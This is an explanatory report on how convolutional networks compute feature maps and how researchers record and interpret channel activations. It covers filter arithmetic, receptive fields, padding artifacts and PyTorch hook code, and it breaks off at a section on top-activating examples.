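# Feature maps in convolutional networks: how they are computed and when they are interpretable

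## Filters, channels and the question of what they mean

A convolutional neural network is a computer program used mostly for recognising what is in an image. It passes the image through a series of layers, each of which applies many small filters, blocks of numbers that respond to particular local patterns. One filter's responses at each position in its input form a grid called a feature map. Although the filters are learned in training rather than written by hand, a fair number respond to things people have words for, such as an edge at a certain angle, a wheel or the head of a dog. Others respond to patterns that no one can describe briefly. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to tell the two kinds apart and to work out whether the difference affects how the network works.

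A computer represents a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. A layer takes in a stack of grids and outputs another stack, and the grids tend to get smaller and more numerous deeper in the network. The last layer gives one score for each class the network can choose from, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine".

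These scores are useless at first because the filters hold random numbers. Training consists of running labelled photographs through the network, measuring how far the scores are from the correct label, calculating how much each number in the network contributed to the error, and shifting each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process is repeated with other photographs many millions of times.

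### One edge filter and the words for its parts

A simple example is a 3×3 filter whose *weights* are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right column, applied to a grey image in which black is 0 and white is 1. At each position in the image, the computer multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The sum is the *activation* at that position. It is 3 where the image goes from black on the left to white on the right, −3 where it goes from white to black, and 0 where the brightness is uniform, because the two sides cancel. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, but only those that go from dark to light.

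Most of the networks discussed here then apply a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports choosing it over an older S-shaped function because the network trained much faster with it. After the ReLU, a filter that detects dark-to-light edges gives 0 for both a light-to-dark edge and a blank wall, so its output measures only how strongly a dark-to-light edge is present. Results can therefore depend on whether a study takes activations before or after the ReLU.

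A layer applies many filters to the same input, and each filter has its own slot in the output, called a *channel*. The photograph's three colour grids are channels too. For any one photograph, the edge filter's channel holds one feature map. If the photograph shows a white door in a dark wall, the map is bright along the left side of the door and zero nearly everywhere else. Each filter in the next layer takes in all of these channels, so it can combine a vertical edge with a horizontal one and respond to corners.

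*Unit* is a looser word for whatever a study interprets as one item. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists several candidates: a single neuron (one filter at one position), a channel, a layer, or the score for a class. In convolutional layers the usual choice is the channel, because a filter has the same weights everywhere and one explanation of its response therefore applies at every position. This choice also leaves far fewer units to interpret. For example, the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained has 650,000 neurons but only 1,376 channels in its convolutional layers. Many researchers nevertheless use "neuron" to mean a whole channel.

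*Zoom In*, an essay by a group at the AI company OpenAI (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defines two further terms in its glossary. A *feature* is "a scalar function of the input", which means any rule that turns an image into a single number. This definition is deliberately broad, and many features in this sense are of no interest. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the channels in a layer.

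The edge filter shows why both words are needed. If the layer also has a filter with all the signs flipped, that filter responds to edges that run from light to dark. The sum of the two channels after the ReLU is high at any vertical edge, whichever side is darker. (Before the ReLU, the two would cancel everywhere.) The feature "vertical edge of either kind" therefore corresponds to a direction that combines both channels, not to either channel alone. A single channel is the simplest kind of direction, with all the weight on that channel. A layer with 64 channels has 64 of these and infinitely many mixtures. Anyone who studies channels one at a time is assuming that the interesting features are among those 64.

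### The networks and the photographs

A handful of networks and two collections of photographs turn up in study after study.

The most important collection is ImageNet. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it dates from 2009 and takes its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of meanings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on it, which began in 2010. When a paper on interpretability mentions ImageNet, it nearly always means the contest's subset of 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million training photographs. Dogs are heavily over-represented, with around a hundred of the categories being kinds of dog.

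AlexNet, built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, made learned filters the normal way to do computer vision. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that engineers previously designed features by hand, as fixed recipes for summarising the edges and gradients in a patch of image. Training adjusted only the classifier that used those features. Engineers knew what each feature measured because they had specified it. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones (in which every output depends on every input), all learned from raw pixels. In the 2012 contest, a group of seven such networks cut the top-5 error (the share of photographs whose true label is not among the five best guesses) from 26.2% to 15.3%.

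*VGG-16*, from Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), is deeper and more uniform. It has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3 × 3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. The number of channels rises from 64 to 512. Simonyan and Zisserman put their two best models online for other researchers, which partly explains why VGG networks appear so often in later work.

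*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced *InceptionV1*, also known as GoogLeNet. Most of its 22 layers belong to nine modules that run 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side and join their channels into one output. A name like "mixed4c" refers to one of these modules. Despite its depth, the network has about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet.

*ResNet-50* uses shortcut connections to make a depth of 50 layers workable. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that an ordinary 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one. They therefore added the input of each small block of layers to its output, channel by channel, so that the block only has to learn a correction. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network did better than the 18-layer one. The shortcuts also affect interpretation,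 because a channel after the addition holds a running sum of contributions from several blocks rather than the output of one filter.

The second collection is *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), whose labels name scenes, such as "bedroom" or "canyon", rather than objects. It contains about 10 million photographs, but most studies use one of two subsets, Places205 (2.5 million photographs in 205 categories) or Places365 (1.8 million training photographs in 365). Zhou and colleagues also trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a VGG network on these subsets, so researchers can compare the same design under two sets of labels. This helps in judging what a channel means. If a channel in a Places network responds to lamps, that response cannot have come directly from a lamp label, because the set has none.

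### What training does not require

Training lowers an error that depends only on the final class scores. A network that spread "dog" over 500 channels in no readable pattern would therefore have the same error as one that kept it in a single channel, provided the scores were the same. The training procedure alone gives no reason to expect channels that match words.

Many filters and channels still seem to match recognisable visual features. The 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer include edge filters at various angles, similar to the hand-made one above, and filters for blobs of contrasting colour. They began as random noise and took shape "purely by minimizing classification loss", as Dive into Deep Learning puts it. There is little dispute about this layer. In deeper layers, Olah and colleagues report channels in InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, grouped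 into families that cover different orientations. Later layers have channels for floppy ears and wheels, and one for dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. They also found curve channels in AlexNet, in a ResNet and in VGG-19, a deeper sibling of VGG-16, though they call this part of their evidence anecdotal.

A network that must distinguish a hundred kinds of dog will probably do better if it first locates the dog's head. This explains why information about the head's location should be somewhere in the network, but not why it should be in a single channel.

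Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether features can be understood. They think the typical channel, or failing that some other direction, is understandable, based on thousands of hours spent studying individual cases. Sceptics reply that networks rely mostly on texture and local detail, that the features people can name matter less than the ones they can't, or that researchers have misread the channels they claim to understand. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people lack words for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". A channel for dog fur and a channel for dogs will respond to much the same ImageNet photographs, because dog fur and dogs usually appear together in ImageNet.

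Even on a generous count, some channels match no labelled concept. *Learned Features* cites a test that compared each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network with a list of more than 1,000 labelled concepts. It found no match for 193 of them. The count does not show whether those 193 channels are meaningless or track something missing from the list.

### Old networks in 2026

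The main alternative to convolutional networks in computer vision is now the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and mixes information between patches, however far apart they are. *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework* (2025) says that transformers match or outperform convolutional networks when the training set is large enough, though the system it proposes for reading chest X-rays is itself convolutional. Convolutional networks tend to do better with little data. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) attributes this to two assumptions built into convolution: that nearby pixels are related and that the same filter is useful everywhere. A transformer has to learn such things from examples. The review also says that extensively trained transformers cope better than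 convolutional networks when something blocks part of the object or the style of image changes.

Work on convolution continues. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) presents a purely convolutional network that beats several leading transformers on ImageNet. It would be a mistake to read too much into this result, because a training set of about a million photographs is small by current standards, and convolution has its advantage on small datasets.

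Older networks are still the standard choice for studying single features. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compares eight vision models with recordings of electrical brain activity. Six of the models are convolutional, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

Most of what follows concerns networks from 2012 to 2015, partly because these were the best available when people began to look inside. They are also convenient to study. A feature map keeps the layout of the photograph, so one can lay it over the image and see where the channel responded. The weights connecting two channels in neighbouring layers form a small grid, which is sometimes legible. For example, between an early curve channel and a later one, Olah and colleagues found positive weights arranged along a curve. InceptionV1 has a little over 5,000 channels in its nine modules, few enough for a patient team to examine.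 However, a result about AlexNet does not automatically apply to a transformer.

### Three questions about a channel

For the hand-made edge filter, only the way its map is computed needs explaining. That explanation covers which pixels contribute to each number, how the size of the grid depends on the layer, and what a researcher has to store to compare the maps of thousands of photographs.

A learned channel deep inside ResNet-50 needs the same explanation, but nobody designed it, so its map may have no meaning. Labeling the channel "dog head" requires evidence that this label fits better than "brown fur" or no label.

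A channel can have a clear meaning without the network relying on it. It could track dog heads perfectly while every later layer gave it a weight close to zero, and switching it off would then change almost nothing. The network's output might depend mostly on channels that nobody can interpret.

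## How a filter slides across a layer and produces a feature map

The computer calculates each number in a feature map as in the edge filter example, with a sum of products usually followed by a ReLU, except that it adds a *bias* to the sum before any ReLU. The bias is a constant that belongs to the filter, and training adjusts it along with the weights. The computer repeats this calculation as it moves the filter across the whole input.

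Before the ReLU, the activation in row k and column l of the map is

z(k, l) = b + Σ w(c, u, v) × I(c, s·k + u − p, s·l + v − p)

and after the ReLU it is max(0, z(k, l)). Here I is the input, w the weights and b the bias. The sum runs over every input channel c and over every row u and column v of the filter, with rows and columns counted from 0. The *stride* s is the number of cells the filter moves at each step. The *padding* p is the width of a border of extra cells, usually zeros, that most networks add around the input.

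Strictly speaking, this operation is a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter before sliding it. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that the two are interchangeable when the network learns its filters. The flip matters for a filter written by hand, because it would turn a detector of dark-to-light edges into a detector of light-to-dark ones.

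### An edge worked by hand

Suppose the input is a 5 × 5 image in which every row is 0 0 0 1 1, so the left is black and the right is white. The filter is the 3 × 3 edge filter from before, whose rows are all −1 0 1. With a stride of 1 and no padding, it fits in three positions across and three down, so the feature map is 3 × 3.

In the first position, the filter covers only black pixels, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, each row under the filter is 0 0 1 and contributes 1, so the three rows give 3. After another step, each row is 0 1 1, and the sum is again 3 because the middle pixel has a weight of 0. Moving the filter down gives the same sums because the image's rows are identical, so every row of the map is 0 3 3. The edge is a single line, but the response is two cells wide because the filter straddles the edge in two positions.

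Now suppose the bias is −1, and compare the image with its mirror image.

| Each row of the image | Sum of products | With bias −1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 3 3 | −1 2 2 | 0 2 2 |
| 1 1 0 0 0 | −3 −3 0 | −4 −4 −1 | 0 0 0 |

The bias works as a threshold. A faint edge from 0 to 0.3 would give a sum of 0.9, but the bias would bring it below zero and the ReLU would then set it to zero.

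The mirrored edge, from light to dark, leaves an empty map, so an image can contain an edge even when the map is empty. Testing this channel only on dark-to-light edges would not justify labelling it "vertical edges", because it misses the light-to-dark ones. Later layers can't recover those edges from this channel, since they receive only its output after the ReLU.

### How large the map is

On an input n cells wide, a filter of width f can travel n + 2p − f cells from its starting position before it reaches the far side. Dividing by the stride gives the number of steps, and adding one counts the starting position:

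output width = floor((n + 2p − f)/s) + 1

"Floor" means rounding down, which drops a last step that would carry the filter past the edge.

The filters in AlexNet's first layer are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, producing 55 × 55 maps. Without padding, an input width of 227 gives the correct map width, (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55. But Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their images as 224 pixels wide, which has confused people because (224 − 11)/4 is not a whole number. Stanford's CS231n computer vision course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, call 224 "surely incorrect" and suggest that Krizhevsky may have used three extra pixels of padding without mentioning it. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech use 227 as the input width.

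In VGG-16, Simonyan and Zisserman used 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1 and a padding of 1. For an input of width n, the output width is (n + 2 − 3)/1 + 1 = n, so the map stays as large as the input. At the same stride, a padding of (f − 1)/2 has this effect for any odd filter width f.

A stride of 2 gives the same result as sliding the filter one cell at a time and throwing away every second row and column. It can also leave part of the input unused. Dumoulin and Visin show that a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 and a padding of 1 produces a 3 × 3 map from both a 5 × 5 and a 6 × 6 input. On the larger input, the filter never reaches the last row and column of the padding.

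### Why a deep filter is hard to read

The image in the worked example had one channel. A colour photograph has three, so a 3 × 3 filter in VGG-16's first layer consists of three slices with 27 weights in all. The computer runs each slice over its own channel and adds the three resulting grids, cell by cell, into a single map. The filter slides across the width and height of the input but not along the channels, because it spans all of them.

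The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, usually called conv5_3 because it is the third in the fifth block, receives 512 channels. Each of its filters therefore has 512 slices of 3×3 weights, or 4,608 weights in total.

One can print a first-layer filter as a small colour picture because its three slices multiply red, green and blue. One cannot do this for a filter in conv5_3, because its slices multiply the channels of the layer below. The nine weights in its 200th slice, for example, mean little unless one knows what the 200th channel responds to, and that channel in turn depends on 512 others. A weight's size is also a poor guide to its effect, since a large weight does little if it multiplies a channel that is nearly always zero. Researchers have read an algorithm off the weights in some cases, such as the curve channels of InceptionV1, but only after understanding the earlier channels.

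The simplest filter in a deep layer is 1 × 1. It has one weight for each input channel, so it mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. On an image with one channel, it would only rescale the brightness. Before the bias and ReLU are applied, its map shows the dot product of the input channels at each position with one direction, given by the filter's weights. Simonyan and Zisserman tried three such layers in a 16-layer network. The extra mixing made it more accurate than a 13-layer network without them, but VGG-16 was more accurate still because its 3 × 3 filters in the same places also used information from neighbouring positions.

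### What happens when the image moves

Each map in AlexNet's first layer has 55 × 55 activations, all of which use the same weights. In Stanford CS231n's calculation, the layer's 96 maps contain 290,400 activations, and each needs 363 weights and a bias. Separate weights and biases for every activation would total about 105.7 million parameters, while sharing them within each map reduces the total to 34,944. Sharing relies on the assumption that the same filter is useful everywhere, which makes less sense for images such as centred portraits, where the eyes and hair are always in the same places.

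Sharing weights also means that when a pattern shifts in the image, its response shifts with it in the feature map, a property called *translation equivariance*. If the edge in the worked example moves one pixel to the left, so that the rows read 0 0 1 1 1, the sums change from 0 3 3 to 3 3 0, and the response also moves one cell to the left.

A stride greater than 1 weakens this property. With a stride of 2, the filter skips the middle position, and the original image gives 0 3. Moving the edge one pixel to the left gives 3 0, which shifts the response by a whole cell. Moving it one pixel to the right gives 0 3 again. The map shifts exactly with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of the stride. Across several layers, the combined stride is the product of the layers' strides.

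Equivariance is different from *invariance*, which means that the output does not change at all when the image moves. A classifier needs some invariance, because a cat is a cat wherever it sits in the photograph. Pooling layers provide a little of it. The usual kind, max pooling, divides each map into blocks of 2 × 2 cells and keeps the largest activation in each block, which discards 75% of the activations. If a block contains 0 2 above 0 2, the result is 2. The result would be the same if the two columns changed places, so the pooled map records that the pattern occurred in the block but not where. (Average pooling would give 1 in both cases.)

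Pooling has no weights and treats each channel separately, so the number of channels stays the same and each pooled map still corresponds to one filter. Some networks, including ResNet-50, end with *global average pooling*, which reduces each map to its mean.

### How much of the photograph affects one activation

An activation in the first layer depends on a patch of the input as wide as the filter. An activation in a deeper layer depends on several activations in the layer before it, each with its own patch, so its *receptive field*, the region of the input that can affect it, is larger.

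Two numbers are enough to follow this growth. Let r be the width of the receptive field in pixels, and let j be the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells' fields. For the photograph itself, both are 1. A filter of width f covers f neighbouring cells. The first of them contributes r pixels, and each of the remaining f − 1 extends the field by another j. If the layer has stride s, its own cells lie s times as far apart as those of its input. Therefore

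r_new = r + (f − 1)j

j_new = j·s

Pooling layers follow the same rule. In VGG-16, the first two convolutional layers widen the receptive field from 1 to 3 and then to 5 pixels. The first pooling layer, with f = 2 and s = 2, widens it to 6 and doubles the spacing. Each 3 × 3 layer then adds 4 pixels instead of 2, until the next pooling layer doubles the spacing again.

| Last convolutional layer of each block | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing (pixels) | Map size |
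|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 5 | 1 | 224 × 224 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 2 | 112 × 112 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 4 | 56 × 56 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 8 | 28 × 28 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 16 | 14 × 14 |

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a receptive field of 212 pixels and a spacing of 32 for VGG-16. These figures include the pooling layer after conv5_3, which adds 16 pixels to the receptive field.

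They also derive where each field lies. For conv5_3, their formula puts the field of a cell in column u between pixels 16u − 90 and 16u + 105, counting from 0. The leftmost cell's field therefore begins 90 pixels outside the photograph. Only columns 6 and 7 have fields that fit inside a width of 224 pixels, and the same holds for the rows, so only the four middle cells of the 14 × 14 map are unaffected by padding.

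In networks with parallel branches or shortcuts, the path with the largest receptive field determines the receptive field of the output. For ResNet-50, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual input. In principle, every pixel can affect every cell of the network's final maps, so a bright cell in the top left corner of a map could be a response to something in the bottom right of the image.

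### Most of the influence comes from the middle

In practice this is unlikely, because pixels near the centre of the field have many more routes to the activation than pixels at its edge. For example, if a single row of pixels passes through three layers with filters of width 3, the field is seven pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from those pixels to one output cell are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

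Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens as the layers pile up. They define the *effective receptive field* as the region of pixels whose influence on the activation is more than negligible, and they measure influence by how much the activation changes when a pixel changes slightly. If all weights are equal and there is no ReLU, this influence is proportional to the number of routes, and its distribution approaches a bell curve. The standard deviation of the curve after n layers is

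√(n(f² − 1)/12)

With 3 × 3 filters, this comes to about 2.6 pixels after 10 layers and 5.2 after 40. The full, or theoretical, receptive field grows from 21 to 81 pixels over the same range. Quadrupling the depth makes the theoretical field almost four times as wide but only doubles the effective one.

The proof does not cover trained networks, in which the weights vary and a ReLU blocks some of the routes, so Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of every input pixel on the central output cell. In a ResNet for labelling the pixels of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, which is less than a tenth of the theoretical area. A second ResNet, for classifying images of 32 × 32 pixels, had a theoretical field of 74 × 74, but its effective field did not fill the image.

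This partly justifies overlaying a feature map on the photograph and reading a bright cell as a response to whatever lies beneath it. But the measurements are averages, so an object far from that spot can still affect the cell's value in a particular photograph.

Older papers can use these terms differently. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence an activation, as do Simonyan and Zisserman. It keeps "receptive field" for the patch that a filter covers in the layer just below. In this report, "receptive field" means the whole theoretical field, and "effective receptive field" has the meaning that Luo and colleagues gave it.

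### When the border shows up in the map

Padding can create responses in a feature map that don't correspond to anything in the image. Suppose the 5 × 5 image is all white and the network adds a border of zeros one cell wide. The edge filter would give 0 everywhere without the border, but with it the middle rows of the map are 3 0 0 0 −3, because the filter responds to the step between the black border and the white image. After the bias and the ReLU, a bright line remains down the left side of the map.

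Preprocessing can soften this effect at the first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman subtract the average colour of the training photographs from each pixel, so a border of zeros has that average colour. This does not help in deeper layers. After a ReLU, zero is the lowest value an activation can have, and a border of zeros may differ sharply from the cells next to it.

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found a case where such lines had practical consequences. A traffic light detector found a light with a high score in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, although the main difference between the frames was a small vertical shift. The detector used the 512 maps of its network's eleventh convolutional layer. When the researchers averaged these maps over many scenes, lines appeared that matched nothing on the road.

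To isolate the lines, they fed the network an image of all zeros. The first layer's average map was uniform, as expected. The second layer's map was uniform except for a border one cell wide, because the first layer's biases had turned the blank image into nonzero values, which differed from the zeros used as padding. The border grew thicker with each layer, and from the eighth layer on, the lines spread inwards.

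They raised the detector's score for "background" in a band near the top of the image. A clearly visible traffic light inside this band scored only 7%, but moving the scene up or down made the light detectable again. Alsallakh and colleagues then placed a light at one position after another, and the detector failed exactly within the band. This is strong evidence that location alone caused the misses.

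The fix supports the same explanation. Mirror padding fills the border with copies of the cells next to it, so there is no artificial step. Switching to it without retraining let the detector find lights in the former blind spots. After retraining, average precision, which summarizes how complete and accurate the detections are, rose from 49.6% to 57%. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area they cover together.

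The leftover row and column that a stride of 2 can produce also affect what the filters learn. ResNet-50 shrinks its maps with padded filters that have a stride of 2. At an input width of 224, those filters reach the padding at the top and left but never at the bottom and right. During training they therefore cover zeros more often on two of their sides, and Alsallakh and colleagues found lopsided average weights in several layers. At 225 pixels, the steps fit exactly and the filters reach the padding on all four sides. Retraining at that size removed most of the asymmetry and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. All five networks they tried improved, by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, so the gain is less likely to be chance than if they had tested only one. VGG-16 does not have this problem at 224 pixels, because it shrinks its maps by pooling 2 × 2 blocks without padding.

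### Position information from the borders

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found that commonly used networks encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position, even though a filter applies the same weights everywhere in the photograph. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, traced this to zero padding. Networks encoded position with zero padding but not without padding. The padding gives the network a way to locate patterns relative to the borders, and each further layer carries the borders' influence towards the middle. Alsallakh and colleagues add that the image sizes in earlier studies of this kind caused uneven padding, which may account for part of the effect.

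*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives global pooling, which averages each feature map into a single number, because the network encodes position channel by channel. An object's location can therefore still affect how strongly different channels respond after the spatial grids are gone.

Some channels may respond almost only to the border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes units whose activation patterns reveal the padding and argues that they are probably present in the vast majority of models trained with a fixed kind of padding. Such padding remains popular because these models score better on test images from the same source as the training images.

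This makes individual maps harder to interpret. A channel that activates along the top of outdoor photographs may be responding to the sky or to the upper border. Ordinary photographs can't show which, because the sky is nearly always at the top. It can help to run the network on a blank image, which has a border but no sky, or on a photograph turned upside down.

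## How activations are recorded over a set of images

A single feature map shows where a channel responded in one photograph, which is rarely enough to guess what the channel responds to in general. So researchers run the trained network on thousands of photographs (the *probe images*) and compare the maps. The recording is mostly routine, but each decision about what data to keep affects how researchers later interpret the channel.

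### Copying a layer's output with a hook

Normally a network returns only its class scores, and the software discards each layer's output once the later layers have used it. A *hook* is a small function that the software runs whenever a particular layer finishes. It receives the layer's output and can copy it. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the procedure looks roughly like this:

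```
saved = []

def keep(layer, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().clone().cpu())

hook = conv5_3.register_forward_hook(keep)
network.eval()                  # switch off training behaviour
with torch.no_grad():
    for batch in probe_images:
        network(batch)          # forward pass; keep() runs on the way
hook.remove()

maps = torch.cat(saved)         # images × channels × height × width
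```

Recording the activations of layer conv5_3 in VGG-16 for 50,000 photographs produces an array, `maps`, with the shape 50,000 × 512 × 14 × 14. The entry `maps[7, 200]` is the 14 × 14 feature map of channel 200 for photograph 7, counting from 0.

Some recording mistakes produce no error message. Without `eval()`, batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, uses the mean and spread of the current batch, so a photograph's map depends on which other photographs are in the batch. If the hook doesn't call `clone()`, it may keep a reference to the output instead of a copy. Many implementations let the ReLU overwrite its input to save memory, so a researcher who meant to record the values from before the ReLU gets the values from after it.

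The photographs must also be prepared the same way as the training images. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), which examines four ImageNet networks, resizes all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs to 224 × 224 pixels and then normalises them as each network requires.

### Why few studies keep everything

One photograph produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations in conv5_3. At four bytes each, these take about 0.4 MB, so 50,000 photographs need about 20 GB. That fits on a laptop's disk, though often not in its memory. But conv5_3 is one of the smallest convolutional layers in VGG-16. The 13 layers together produce about 13.5 million activations per photograph, or 2.7 TB for all 50,000.

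Most studies therefore reduce the maps or sample from them. For conv5_3 and 50,000 photographs, the savings are large:

| What is kept | Values per photograph | Total size | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full maps | 100,352 | 20 GB | Nothing |
| All channels at 10 positions | 5,120 | 1 GB | Most positions and the layout |
| One mean or maximum per channel | 512 | 100 MB | The layout |
| The 100 strongest photographs per channel | – | 0.4 MB | All other photographs |

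The count in the last row includes one activation and one photograph number per entry. The maps don't need to be stored, because running the network again on the same photograph reproduces them.

### Before or after the ReLU

Activations recorded after the ReLU don't show how far below zero a channel was. For example, one curve channel in InceptionV1 averages about −200 before the ReLU and is positive in only about 11% of cases. Its most negative values come from curves in other orientations, but this pattern is lost when the ReLU sets all negative values to zero. However, differences among the negative values don't affect the network's output.

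In ResNet-50 and many other networks, batch normalisation sits between the convolution and the ReLU. After training, it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. A positive multiplier preserves the ranking of photographs by activation, and a negative one reverses it. Normalisation also usually shifts the zero point, so values recorded before it do not show which activations the ReLU will set to zero.

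### Reducing a map to one number

Ranking photographs by how strongly a channel responds requires a single number for each map. Suppose a channel's map has 196 cells. For a photograph with a small dog's head, one cell is 49 and the rest are 0, and for a photograph of a carpet, every cell is 1. The dog ranks first by maximum (49 to 1), but the carpet ranks first by mean (1 to 0.25). A researcher who looks only at the top photographs might therefore conclude that the channel detects heads if they rank by maximum, or a texture if they rank by mean.

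*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) uses the mean over all positions as a channel's activation. It covers more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, so keeping full maps would hardly have been practical. It also excludes units whose activation never changes, because they have no behaviour to explain. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the maximum to test whether a channel can distinguish photographs with aeroplanes from those without. The maximum suits small objects, but a single odd cell, such as one that responds to the padding, can determine it.

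The mean also depends on whether one takes it before or after the ReLU. If a map holds −4, −4, −4 and 6, its mean is −1.5 before the ReLU and 1.5 after it. A map with −1 in all four cells has means of −1 and 0, respectively, so it ranks higher than the first map before the ReLU and lower after it. Ranking maps by their maximum gives the same order before and after the ReLU, except that maps with no positive values all tie at zero after it.

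Averaging each of ResNet-50's 2,048 final maps loses nothing that the network uses, because ResNet-50 itself averages each map before it computes the class scores. *Complete or Sparse* records exactly these averages. In VGG-16, however, the layers after conv5_3 have separate weights for different positions, so two maps with the same mean can lead to different scores.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) records a different quantity, an estimate of how much each activation contributes to the score of the network's top class. The method makes these contributions add up to the score, so their sum over a map is the channel's net effect on that score. For ResNet-50, the result is a table with one row per channel and one column for each of 50,000 validation photographs. The table is a poor guide to what a channel responds to, because a channel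 that responds strongly to dogs would have a small contribution wherever the network made little use of it.

Recording activations at a few positions in each image, instead of averaging over positions, preserves which channels were active together at each position. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) samples 10 positions from each ImageNet training photograph. Most positions, such as those in the background, produce only small activations. To avoid spending computing time on them when training sparse autoencoders, Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. Strong activations are therefore over-represented, and anyone using this sample to estimate how often a feature occurs would have to correct for that.

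### Thresholds without the stored data

An activation of 20 may be exceptional for one channel and ordinary for the next. Researchers often deal with this by giving each channel its own threshold, based on its own distribution. Bau, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that a channel exceeds it at 1% of all positions in all photographs, and they highlight the regions above it. (An earlier method from the same group, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), uses 0.5%.)

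Finding this threshold exactly would require sorting all of a channel's activations, or 9.8 million numbers per channel for conv5_3 and 50,000 photographs. Bau (2021), in *Running Statistics for Pytorch*, recommends algorithms that see each batch once, update a small summary and discard the batch. To compute a mean this way, the summary only has to hold the current mean and the count. A percentile is harder, because any activation might lie near the threshold.

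Bau's code, *Running stats objects for pytorch*, uses an algorithm by Karnin, Lang and Liberty. The code collects a channel's activations in a buffer. When the buffer is full, it sorts the values and passes every other one to a second buffer, where each counts as two. For example, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 12 shrink to either 1, 4, 7 and 9 or 2, 5, 8 and 12. The code chooses between the two sets at random, so that the errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. When the second buffer fills up, the code repeats the process, and the remaining values count as four. To find the threshold for the top 1%, the code sorts all the values it still holds and finds the one below which 99% of the total count lies.

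With the default settings, the code stores at most about 50,000 values per channel and has an error of about 0.1%. If this error refers to rank, as is usual for such algorithms, a threshold meant for the top 1% might select anything from 0.9% to 1.1% of the activations. This error rarely matters for a highlighted region, but it is too large for finding the 20 photographs out of 50,000 that activate a channel most strongly, so the code keeps a separate, exact list of the largest values.

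Using the same percentage for every channel also assumes that all features are equally common. If a channel responds to sky and sky fills 10% of the probe images, a 1% threshold highlights only a tenth of its correct responses. A channel that is positive at only 0.3% of positions has a 1% threshold of zero.

The percentage chosen can change the kind of concept that seems to match a channel. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tried cut-offs from the top 0.5% to the top 50% for 100 random channels of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Including more of the activations produced more colour labels and fewer scene labels.

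### The illusion from top examples

A list of the images that activate a channel most strongly takes little storage and is easy to look at, so many claims about channels are based on such lists. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), for example, shows the top 20 microscope images for each concept.

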